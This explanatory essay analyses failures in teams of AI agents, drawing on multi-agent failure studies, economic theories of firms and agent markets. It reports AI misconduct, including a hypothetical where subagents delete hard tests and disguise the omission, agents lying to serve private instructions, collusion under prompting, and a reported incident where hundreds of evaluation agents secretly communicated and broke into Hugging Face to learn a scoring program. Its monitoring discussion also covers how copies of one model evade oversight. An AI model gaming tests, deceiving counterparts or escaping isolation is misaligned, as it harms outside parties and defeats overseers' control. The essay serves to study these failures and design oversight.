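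The comparison with spores also shows that an owner would have to measure whether an agent makes its teammates do worse. An agent that scores 20 alone and 60 in a team may be exploiting its teammates, but it may also be a specialist that is useful only in a team.

### Three failures and how to tell them apart

In defection, a part exploits the whole. In miscoordination, parts share a goal but fail to combine their actions, as when two subagents gave the same database field different names. In collective misdirection, the parts combine their actions well but pursue a goal that their principal did not set.

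Collective misdirection could occur in the shop even if its subagents' work is consistent. Suppose the subagents discover that the owner's software accepts the job once every test passes. The test subagent removes the difficult tests, the checkout subagent leaves out the feature those tests covered, and the documentation subagent rewrites the help page so that the omission looks deliberate. A reviewer who checks only for consistency would approve the work because the changes fit together.

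Three questions help separate these failures:

| Question | Defection | Miscoordination | Collective misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does better information cure it? | No, and it may help the defector | Usually | Only if the agents had misunderstood what the principal wanted |
| Does the part gain at the others' expense? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Does the group stay coherent? | Less so as defection spreads | No | Yes |

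The owner can test the effect of information by giving every subagent the facts it lacked and repeating the job. To test for gain, the owner can change only one subagent's behaviour and compare the scores. Coherence is easier to observe, since the records show whether the agents' outputs fit together and whether the agents act on one another's messages.

No single answer is decisive. For example, more information might not fix miscoordination because the agents ignore it. An agent can also gain by accident, as the checkout subagent would if a mistaken message led its teammate to lend it test runs. The answers depend, too, on which group counts as the whole. A sales agent that keeps a secret from a customer's agent may serve its own firm well while harming the pair of agents.

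### What "inter-agent misalignment" mostly records

The best-known catalogue of failures in language-model teams is MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers more than 1,600 traces, the step-by-step records of a team's messages and actions, from seven software frameworks for building such teams. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the team did not achieve its task, and they grouped 14 kinds of failure into three categories. One trace can contain several failures, so the shares below are of all recorded failures.

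| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Repeating a finished step, ignoring the task's requirements, not recognizing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | About 32% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent, drifting from the task |
| Task verification | About 24% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

Three people independently labelled 15 traces to test the categories. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the shares mean little, because this sample was small and a language model did most of the labelling in the full collection.

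"Misalignment" means something different in the MAST category than it usually does in AI safety, where it refers to a system's goals differing from what people intended. Only one of the category's six kinds of failure, withholding information, suggests an agent working against its teammates. It made up less than 1% of all recorded failures, and an agent can withhold a fact because it doesn't realize that someone needs it. The most common kind in the category, at about 13% of all failures, was an agent acting in a way that didn't match its own reasoning, which could also happen to an agent working alone.

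In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) wanted to turn traces of inter-agent misalignment into exercises about what another agent knows or intends. They set aside 258 of the 423 traces at the start because these came from mathematics problems in which a model worked with a program that only ran its code. The program had no beliefs or plans to misjudge, so the problem was how the model used its tool.

Ishfaq and Melo separately examined 242 traces from other set-ups. In 39 of them (16%), one agent had clearly failed to take account of another's role, knowledge or intentions. In one, an agent responsible for a music service needed an access token, but a supervising agent kept supplying account passwords. In another, a programming agent wrote times as hours and minutes, but the scheduling software accepted only whole hours, and the testing agent did not check which format the programmer had assumed.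 None of these agents gained anything from the mistakes, and one more question would probably have prevented each of them.

The 16% counts only cases where Ishfaq and Melo found evidence of a better action and a question with a reasonably clear answer. This excluded many ambiguous cases, so the figure does not estimate how often agents misjudge one another. The share also varied within one framework, from 28 of 53 traces for GPT-4o to none of 86 for an older coding model. Ishfaq and Melo did not look for exploitation, so the conclusion that the category mostly covers miscoordination rests on its definitions and these examples. Counting defections would require a record of what each agent stood to gain.

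Cemri and colleagues also tried repairs in ChatDev, a framework that gives agents the roles of a small software company. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate on a small set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Letting the agents repeat their work until a lead agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6%. The improvement from clearer roles is consistent with miscoordination being part of the problem. But most tasks still failed, and some of those failures may have come from the model's limited programming ability rather than from interactions between the agents.

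### How much better information helps

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of information more directly. Teams of mostly small, openly available models answered questions over several rounds, and each agent saw the others' answers. The study analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

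On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the teams look up evidence roughly halved the failure rate, from 74.6% to 36.4%. The evidence may have helped by supplying facts that no agent knew, in which case it would have helped a single agent too. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

The failures that better evidence doesn't fix often involve how a group handles a mistake. Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly, and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates. However, a misunderstanding of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Many of these problems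 began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

An agent that gives up a correct answer because its teammates disagree gains nothing by doing so, so this is miscoordination too. But the team already contained the right answer, and sending more messages might only have strengthened the majority. An engineer would do better to have the software keep minority answers and require evidence before the team settles on one. (The comparison cannot show that premature agreement caused the failures, because hard questions may produce both.)

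### Agents that work for different principals

The teams in MAST each served one user, so their agents had little reason to cheat. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that represent different people or firms. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers, most of them at the software company Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. The agents' interests were compatible in some scenarios, such as preparing a legal document, and conflicted in others, such as negotiating a contract.

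They judged each run on the state of the software environment, the quality of the final product and each agent's conduct towards its own principal. By comparing an agent's claims with records of its actions, they identified false statements that its messages alone would not reveal. They found 20 kinds of failure in four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting faithfully.

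Even agents with compatible interests often failed to ask for what they needed. One agent reported that an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet had not been provided, although two agents in its directory held them and it had contacted neither. A lead agent's decision to contact others depended mostly on whether its instructions named the documents they held. In another run, an agent found one of its tools blocked and wrongly concluded that it could not reach the web, and its teammates accepted this.

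Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent, unprompted, checked another agent's factual claim against its source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they did not refetch a document or rerun a search. A team could therefore be only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the surrounding software checked the claims. The researchers may have missed some exceptions, because they searched their traces with automatic tools and confirmed the important findings by hand. They also chose scenarios that would reveal failures, and do not claim to measure how common those failures are elsewhere.

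Some of the scenarios with conflicting interests look more like defection. In a simulated security incident, an agent had private instructions to conceal which computer was responsible. Another agent gave it evidence identifying that computer, but it still filed a report naming a decoy, so the failure was not due to missing information. The false report served its principal's private aim at the expense of everyone who relied on it. Calling the agent rogue would be misleading, though, because it followed its instructions.

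In an escrow scenario, the same kind of concealment succeeded because a second agent made a mistake. A platform's agent held $428 while a buyer and a seller disputed a delivery. The platform's agent noticed that the tracking numbers did not match, and the seller's own record showed the wrong postcode. The seller's agent defected by claiming that the postcode was right. The platform's agent accepted the claim without checking it and kept the money on hold instead of refunding the buyer.

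A good overall result can hide misconduct by an individual agent. In one negotiation over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the vendor's agent had revealed information about the cause of the failure that it was required to keep confidential. Withholding information is not always a fault, since a negotiator should keep private the lowest price its client will accept. An evaluator needs to know whom each agent represents and what the rules allow before calling its behaviour defection.

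Agents from different firms can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. When instructions encouraged buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every simulated market, while others consistently refused. None colluded without that encouragement. Colluding buyers would act as a coherent group, and each might gain, but they would undermine the rules that the sellers relied on.

### Correct steps that add up to a wrong result

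A multi-agent system can fail even when no agent makes a mistake given what it knows. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes two ways this can happen. Agents may lack a fact that determines the right action, or their pieces of work may look valid separately but be impossible to combine into a working whole.

A theorem covers the missing fact. Call a possible state of the world *x*, what the agent observes in it Ω(*x*), and the set of valid actions *C*(*x*). A fixed rule for choosing actions from observations can always choose a valid one if and only if, for every observation *y*, the worlds that would produce *y* share at least one valid action:

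⋂<sub>*x*: Ω(*x*) = *y*</sub> *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅

The rule must choose the same action in all worlds that look the same to it, so if it is always right, that action must be valid in all of them. Conversely, if each such set of worlds has a shared valid action, the rule can choose it. When *k* worlds look the same and no two share a valid action, the best random guess succeeds with probability 1/*k*.

Suppose the checkout subagent has to read the new database field, and its information is consistent with the field being named either `address_id` or `delivery_address`. If it must pick one, no amount of reasoning can guarantee that it picks correctly, and neither can adding nine more copies with the same information. But if the owner also accepts asking the migration subagent as a valid action, the checkout subagent can always do that, whichever name is correct. Allowing a subagent to ask or wait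 can therefore make it possible to guarantee a valid action.

Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams changed a shared setting, reversed the change and applied it again. A language model named the current version correctly in all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three different histories looked the same, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, whether it reasoned longer, divided the work into roles or took a majority vote. Guessing would give about 13. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event restored the score to 40. By the information test, this is a very clear case of miscoordination, though the tasks were built to make the hidden event decisive.

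The other failure can persist even with full information about each piece. Suppose three agents record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches. One converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, so a 1-metre beam becomes 40 inches, which converts back to 1.016 metres. Each conversion looks plausible to the two agents that use it, and the contradiction appears only when someone converts the length through all three units and back to the first. In a test where agents combined sets of definitions, Heng found hidden conflicts in nine of 40 results. Checks between pairs detected none of them, and a check of the whole network removed all nine.

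Heng's experiment with a shared budget shows why the information test needs care. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all five runs, typically using about three times the allowance. When the software showed them the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. When the software refused the 21st command, they stayed within the limit every time, as the design guaranteed, and the team's average progress on the task did not fall.

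Showing the agents a running total of their spending barely reduced the team's overspending. This could be miscoordination, because the total didn't include what their teammates were about to spend. It could also be defection, with each agent using up a common resource for its own piece of the work, but the agents shared one task and there is no sign that any of them benefited from the overspending. An owner could separate these explanations by comparing agents scored on their own part with agents scored only on the team's result. If overspending were lower with the team score, a private incentive would be part of the cause. Five runs of each version would be enough to detect only a large difference.

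The theory and the tests come from a single researcher at Tote AI, and other teams have not yet repeated the tests. The practical advice is fairly conventional, since databases have long enforced shared limits and rejected changes based on outdated information. Heng reports that such tools work as well as the new method wherever they already control the relevant state.

### When different motives produce the same behaviour

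To judge whether an agent gained, we need some idea of what it was trying to achieve, and cooperation is weak evidence of that. Perrault and Wilder argue that an agent may help another because it values the other's success in itself, because they share goals, or because it expects something in return. An agent may also find it easier to cooperate with a copy of itself because the copy is easy to predict, even if it doesn't want to cooperate any more than it otherwise would.

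A small formula shows why observers can confuse these motives. Suppose helping costs an agent *c* and brings another agent *b*. The helper gives weight *w* to the other's benefit and expects a return of *s* for itself. It helps if

*wb* + *s* > *c*

Let *c* = 2 and *b* = 6. An agent with *w* = 0.5 that expects no return helps, because 0.5 × 6 = 3 is more than 2. An agent with *w* = 0 that expects a return of 3 also helps, but it would stop if it no longer expected a return. Without a return, the condition for helping becomes *wb* > *c*, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule. But *w* describes what an agent values, so two copies of a model with identical weights could still have *w* = 0.

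Perrault and Wilder propose four kinds of experiment to separate concern for others from calculation about future benefits:

| What the researcher changes | Informative result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners will learn of the choice | The agent helps more when they will | It expects a reputation to pay |
| The reward, from credits to a more pleasant task | The agent still gives some of it away | A pleasant task is of little use for buying favours later |
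| A description that should not affect the other's usefulness | The agent treats the other differently | Only its concern for the other can have changed |
| A description that should affect the other's usefulness | The agent treats the other the same | It is probably not calculating usefulness |

The opposite results often prove little. For example, an agent that treats two equally useful partners the same may care about both equally or about neither. Each experiment also depends on an assumption about what the change affects, so the researchers recommend combining several experiments.

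These experiments tested three models in an invented economy where instances earn credits to keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol gave others' credits more weight and handed over more of its preferred tasks when future partners would see its decisions, so it seems to have cooperated partly for its reputation. Being observed did not make it more willing to accept its own shutdown. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, behaved in broadly similar ways.

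Claude Fable 5.1 was generous whether or not anyone would find out, which suggests it acted more from concern for others than from calculation. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the environment shut that partner down. Publicity did not change this either, so Perrault and Wilder do not attribute it to a strategy for gaining future help.

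Reading the models' explanations would be easier than running experiments, but it can miss the cause of their behaviour. The researchers could read GLM's full reasoning, and most but not all of its changes in behaviour came with a matching explanation. They could read only summaries of Sol's reasoning, and several of its changes in behaviour hardly appeared there. A subagent's logged statement that it is helping the team is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of its motive.

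The models may also have recognized the artificial setting. GLM mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its ordinary responses and in 46% when the instructions called the exercise an evaluation. Sol mentioned it in only four of 400 responses, even though the instructions for some of the 400 also called the exercise an evaluation. A model that does not mention a test therefore does not necessarily believe the situation is real.

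### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

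The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. The principal therefore did not know what its agents had done until about a week after the attack ended.

METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Either could help an agent raise its score, but an agent that steals an answer can use it and stop, whereas knowledge of the scoring would be useful to every agent facing the same evaluation and so worth sharing. A model's explanations can omit what influenced it, so METR's finding is best read as the most plausible account of the evidence rather than as direct knowledge of a motive.

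The incident fits collective misdirection better than the other two failures. The agents coordinated by building a way to communicate despite their supposed isolation, and hundreds of them took part in one operation. OpenAI had not given them the goal of attacking another company. Better information might have stopped them if they had misunderstood which targets were allowed, but it would not have helped if they knew the limits and disregarded them. The counts of agents and messages cannot show which was the case.

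It is harder to tell whether the agents acted for their own gain. Perrault and Wilder note that some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success at the task to benefit the group, whereas a defector would take from the group to help itself. This does not show that the agents valued the group for its own sake. They may have wanted similar instances to succeed, or expected shared knowledge to help them later. Their similarity may also have let them guess where others would look for messages.

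These motives would call for different fixes. If the agents cooperated because their copies shared their goals, giving them opposing goals should end the cooperation. If training had taught them to value whatever group they belonged to, they would keep helping even when that meant failing at their own goals, and the developer would have to change the training. Researchers could test this in a closed simulation by giving copies opposing rewards and checking whether they still shared what they found. As Perrault and Wilder point out, the public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

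A single rogue cell is a poor analogy for the incident, because more than half the agents took part and they cooperated with one another. A cancer usually begins with one cell, whose descendants multiply at their neighbours' expense, but here the harm fell outside the group, on Hugging Face and OpenAI. Removing the first agent to suggest the attack might have delayed it, but the remaining agents would have kept whatever dispositions led them to join.

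The agents caused more harm after they had connected, so the incident also doesn't fit the idea of cancer as disconnection. It is closer to a honeybee colony robbing a weaker colony of its honey, where the robbers cooperate well with their nestmates but harm a different colony. This comparison still leaves out the principal, because no beekeeper sends the bees out with a task.

The comparison with a tumour holds again if we treat OpenAI and its agents as one body. The 700 agents are then a part that exploited the whole, and the failure counts as defection. But drawing the boundary there doesn't make the internal repairs work. Agents assigned to police others from the same population could join in instead, and a monitor that can't see the shared board might find each agent's output harmless. OpenAI would need a monitor outside the group that can detect communication between agents that are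 supposed to be separate, and the authority to stop all the agents at once.

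## Firms and bureaucracies as rival analogies

The cells of a body descend from one egg, and almost none can live outside it. A firm's employees are mostly unrelated, want different things and can resign, yet they still work together to produce goods and services. AI agents with different instructions or owners cannot rely on kinship either, so economists' explanations of what holds a firm together may describe these agents better than cell biology does.

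### Orders in place of bargaining

Economists in the 1930s usually explained coordination by prices. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, not because prices have changed. Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. His main answer was that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to obey directions "within certain limits". The employer can then decide the details later, which helps when nobody can foresee what the work will require.

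The online shop's orchestrator saves the same costs by assigning work to its five subagents instead of having them bid for each piece. An employee, however, agrees to limits on what the employer can order, and Coase calls a contract without any such limits "voluntary slavery". A subagent agrees to nothing, so the limits on what the orchestrator can order have to come from the subagent's training and the owner's permissions.

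Coase also noted that economists who stressed prices thought of society as an organism. The firm was an exception within it because its work was deliberately planned. In those terms, a swarm without an orchestrator resembles an organism, and the shop's team is more like a firm.

### When nobody can see who did the work

Giving orders achieves little if the employer cannot tell who carried them out. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz illustrated this problem in 1972 with two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. No one can tell from the day's total how hard each man lifted, so either can slack off while the other bears part of the loss. They argued that firms solve this by having someone specialize in watching the team. This monitor can change the team's members and keeps whatever is left after paying them, so a careless monitor loses money.

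Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, apply this problem to software agents as well as people. They start from the economist Bengt Holmstrom's result that if self-interested members share the output equally and each bears the cost of their own effort, everyone shirks. Suppose that in a five-person team, one unit of effort costs the member who makes it 1 and adds 3 to the team's output. That member's share of the gain is 3/5 = 0.6, so they lose 0.4 even though the team as a whole gains 2.

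A little concern for the others can reverse this. If the member values each of the four teammates' shares at a fraction *w* of its own, the effort is worth 0.6 + 4 × 0.6*w*, which exceeds 1 once *w* is above one-sixth. Yu and Pant call this concern loyalty, and in their model it also makes effort feel less burdensome. Across 3,125 versions of the model, the most loyal members typically put in 15 times as much effort as the least loyal. That ratio depends on the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence about how loyal real agents are.

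The shop's orchestrator monitors the subagents, but the owner keeps the profit, so the owner is the one with a reason to check that the orchestrator is monitoring them properly.

### A subagent scored only on tests

Monitoring can do harm if it covers only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled workers who divide their effort among several tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing. The model can explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

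Suppose the checkout subagent has a budget for 25 rounds of work. It spends *t* rounds on making tests pass and *q* rounds on code quality, which here means code that programmers can easily understand and change later. The result is worth

3√*t* + 4√*q*

to the owner. The square roots mean that each extra round on the same task adds less than the one before.

| How the subagent divides its work | Rounds on tests | Rounds on quality | Value to the owner |
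|---|---|---|---|
| It maximizes a score for tests passed | 25 | 0 | 15.0 |
| It has no score and splits its time evenly | 12.5 | 12.5 | 24.7 |
| The best possible split | 9 | 16 | 25.0 |

Removing the score raises the value from 15 to 24.7 if the subagent keeps working without it. Employers worry that staff on fixed pay will do the minimum, but a language model usually tries to complete its brief without a bonus. The owner therefore has even less reason to add a narrow score than an employer does.

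Adding a rough measure of quality may not help. Suppose the subagent earns 1 point for each round on tests and half a point for each round on quality. It will still spend all 25 rounds on tests, because a round on tests always earns more. It would be free to follow the split in its brief only if the two rates were equal.

Firms can instead put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. The owner could reward one subagent for passing tests and have an unscored one improve the code. According to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the model can also explain bureaucratic constraints. An employer who cannot reward the important work accurately can forbid activities that compete with it. In the shop, the owner could forbid the checkout subagent to edit the tests that determine its score.

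### Written rules, separate duties and audits

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as administration by general rules, fixed ranks and written files. Powers belong to the office rather than the person holding it, so a new clerk can take over and continue from the files. A fresh subagent with a written brief comes close to the ideal clerk, since it has no career, friends or private business to distract it.

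Written rules make it possible to check behaviour without knowing its motive. If the shop forbids changes to the live database without a backup, a program can check whether a backup exists. The check works the same way whether the migration subagent skipped the backup through haste, confusion or a wish to finish first.

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. For example, the clerk who approves an invoice does not also send the payment. If each of two clerks would independently let a false invoice through once in 100 cases, both will do so about once in 10,000. Copies of a model provide much less protection. If the second copy approves 60% of the false invoices that the first lets through, the pair will pay 60 of every 10,000 false invoices.

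When subagents are copies of one model, audits work better than separating duties. Suppose the owner examines one job in 20, chosen at random, and recognizes any fault in it. A fault that occurs once has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, but one that recurs in 60 jobs has only about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰). Copies tend to repeat the same faults, so even a small sample will often reveal them. The runtime should write the records used in the audit, because a subagent that keeps its own log can leave things out.

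Rules also have a typical failure, in which following the rule becomes the goal. The sociologist Robert Merton described this among officials in 1940. A subagent could likewise satisfy a rule requiring backups by saving a file that nobody can restore.

### Organism, firm and AI agents compared

The table compares the two analogies and notes which of them, if either, AI agents resemble more closely.

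| | Organism | Firm | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the parts' goals | Natural selection on genes that nearly all the cells share | Employees' own lives, plus pay and orders | Neither: training and instructions, which people can change |
| Ability to leave | Almost none, since an animal cell dies outside the body | Employees can resign | Closer to the organism, unless an agent gains access to its weights or a cloud account |
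| Replaceability | High for skin, low for heart muscle | Slow, because new staff need training | Neither: a copy can start in seconds, but without the old one's context |
| Inheritance | Genes, through the germ line | Rules, files and customs that outlast the staff | Some of both: saved notes and instructions, and weights that developers can copy exactly |
| Means of correction | Cell death and immune attack | Orders, pay, dismissal and lawsuits | Neither: people can reset, reinstruct or retrain an agent |
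| Typical failure | Cancer | Shirking, distorted effort, duties that everyone leaves to someone else | Closer to the firm: missed messages and dropped constraints, plus mistakes that all the copies share |

Because a subagent can be copied, its owner can test whether one email changed its decision. A manager cannot test an employee this way, because the employee can't make the same decision twice under identical conditions. If the runtime saved the subagent's context, the owner can rerun the decision a hundred times with the email and a hundred times without it.

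Resetting an agent erases its memory of any past penalty. The owner can also read every message and file that went into a subagent's context, while an employee's thoughts stay private. Even so, the owner can't always tell what influenced the subagent's decision.

A firm must pay enough to keep its staff, and more if their pay depends partly on luck, because most people dislike that risk. Subagents cost money to run but need no wages or compensation for risk. This removes one of economists' standard reasons for keeping bonuses small, but the checkout subagent would neglect quality just as much.

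### An experiment with AI organizations

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well as a firm. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, compared single agents with organizations of agents, using the same model for both. The agents in each organization had different roles, communicated and shared a goal. In each of the 12 tasks, business success conflicted with ethics.

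Ten tasks went to a consultancy of AI agents, in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and one of them wrote the final proposal. Each client's request was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wanted to raise its consumer lending profits by 25%, and noted that its most profitable borrowers, often poorer households and members of some minorities, brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent. The single agent, working without the consultancy, received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before it wrote a proposal. Seven AI models scored the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for how its models should behave.

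A software team handled the other two tasks, with a project manager dividing the work and programmers approving one another's code. One program had to pick 50 news articles that would attract many views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured views, false articles, costs and missed cases, so these scores did not depend on an AI judge.

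The table shows how much higher or lower the organizations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

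With Opus 4.1, the organizations achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically in all three settings. Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal earned the top ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points (1.59 standard deviations) on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38. However, only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethics specialists.

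With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, single agents and organizations became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap. OpenAI's models mostly did not, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both as a single agent and as an organization, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly. All five models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that such a gap can occur than of how large it is today.

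Some of the conflict between business and ethics comes from the scoring. The business criteria penalize a consultancy proposal that switches to a "more generic or ethical problem", so an agent that offers the bank a fairer plan loses business points. The software tasks don't have this problem, and their gaps were smaller. The comparison also held the model constant but not the amount of computation, so extra work by the teams could explain some of their business advantage.

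### Divided responsibility or a cellular failure

The run records suggest that the organizations neglected ethics when they divided the work. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider them. Some agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from agents willing to go along.

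One agent on a software team wrote in the documentation that the system would limit misinformation. Another wrote ranking code that based 70% of each article's priority on how likely it was to be false, with the likeliest first. Neither noticed the contradiction, and 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. In another run, a programmer agent that had its own balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation.

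Divided responsibility explains these failures better than any cellular analogy does. No agent multiplied at the others' expense or gained by harming its teammates. Levin's idea of cancer as lost connection fits the ignored emails, but on his account a disconnected cell goes back to feeding itself. These agents kept working for the client, and did so more effectively. The closest thing to selection was that willing agents' contributions spread further than the objectors'. No later agent inherited anything from this, so the advantage could not build up as it does in a tumour. The harm would have fallen on borrowers, readers and patients outside the organization. The same happens when each department of a company completes its part of a harmful product and assumes another has considered the customers.

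The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because it comes mainly from reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues also varied the structure, size and roles of 90 consultancies and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. But all of them divided the work, so this comparison could not show the effect of division itself. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that a model's training can offset much of that effect. A direct test would be to write the ethical constraint into every agent's brief, or to let one named agent veto the proposal. If divided responsibility is the cause, either change should raise the ethics scores without a new model.

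These failures also show a drawback of separating easily measured tasks from the rest. The separation keeps the pursuit of a higher test score from harming code quality, but it creates more of the narrow jobs whose holders overlooked ethics.

### Markets built for AI agents

Agents that belong to different owners have no common employer to give them orders. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They call a set of linked markets for agents a "sandbox economy" and describe it by whether anyone designed it and how easily events inside it affect the human economy. Unless the current course changes, they expect a sandbox economy that nobody planned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. No single company or government could add those barriers, because they depend on everyone's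 combined choices.

Tomašev and colleagues give an example in which two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, receives payment in a currency made for agents, and spends it later on a request that matters more to its user. The researchers also propose auctions to divide scarce resources, "mission economies" that direct agents' work towards a public goal, and digital credentials that let agents establish whom they can trust. A separate currency would also give people some protection from crashes in agent markets. Automated trading programs are suspected of causing the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. If agents traded in their own currency and people oversaw its exchange for ordinary money, a similar crash might do less damage to people's savings. The protection can only be partial, because a market with no connection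 to the human economy would be useless.

Coase's theory also suggests that if agents make it very cheap to find prices and negotiate contracts, firms may buy on the market what they now organize by giving orders. The savings may shrink, though, if every assistant keeps bargaining to get its user a slightly better deal. Tomašev and colleagues call this "high-frequency negotiation" and cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better terms. An advantage of 10 cents a deal hardly matters to someone who makes three deals a week, but at 1,000 deals a day it comes to $100 a day. Giving every user's agent the same starting budget would not remove this advantage.

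### Whether contracts and sanctions can work on agents

Markets and firms both rely on rewards and penalties, and one objection is that these presuppose something agents may lack:

1. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent cares about the loss and expects it to follow from what it does.
2. A subagent that stops after its job keeps no money, and the next copy may know nothing about the penalty.
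3. Contracts and sanctions that discipline people may therefore have no effect on subagents.

A related difficulty, according to Carichon and colleagues, is that the law cannot hold AI agents separately accountable for what they produce, especially when several answer to the same authority. The models in Perrault and Wilder's invented economy did respond to credits that kept them running, which is some evidence against the pessimistic reading of the first premise. But their responses changed with the wording, so a market designer could not rely on them.

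One reply is that the penalty can fall on the owner. Suppose a marketplace requires each seller to deposit $500 and keeps the money if the seller's agent misstates what the seller has in stock. The penalty may not change the agent's behavior, but it gives the seller a reason to restrict or replace the agent. The marketplace would need credentials tied to the seller, who could otherwise abandon the deposit and return under a new name.

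Rewards can also act during training, before the agent makes any contract. Yu and Pant, translating from people to software, turn concern for teammates into an extra term in an agent's reward, and tolerance of effort into an adjustment to its computing budget. Training on that reward can change what the agent does later, even if it never receives another reward. The developer then has the same problem as the owner who scored the checkout subagent on tests, because the agent won't be trained on whatever the reward leaves out.

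Other institutional rules work even if agents have no motive to follow them. Heng's team of agents, for example, kept to its command limit once the software enforced it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agent currencies could be exchanged for limited budgets of computation or real-world action, which would restrict even an agent that placed no value on money. The shop's owner would do better to set a spending limit for a subagent that lasts an hour than to threaten it with a fine.
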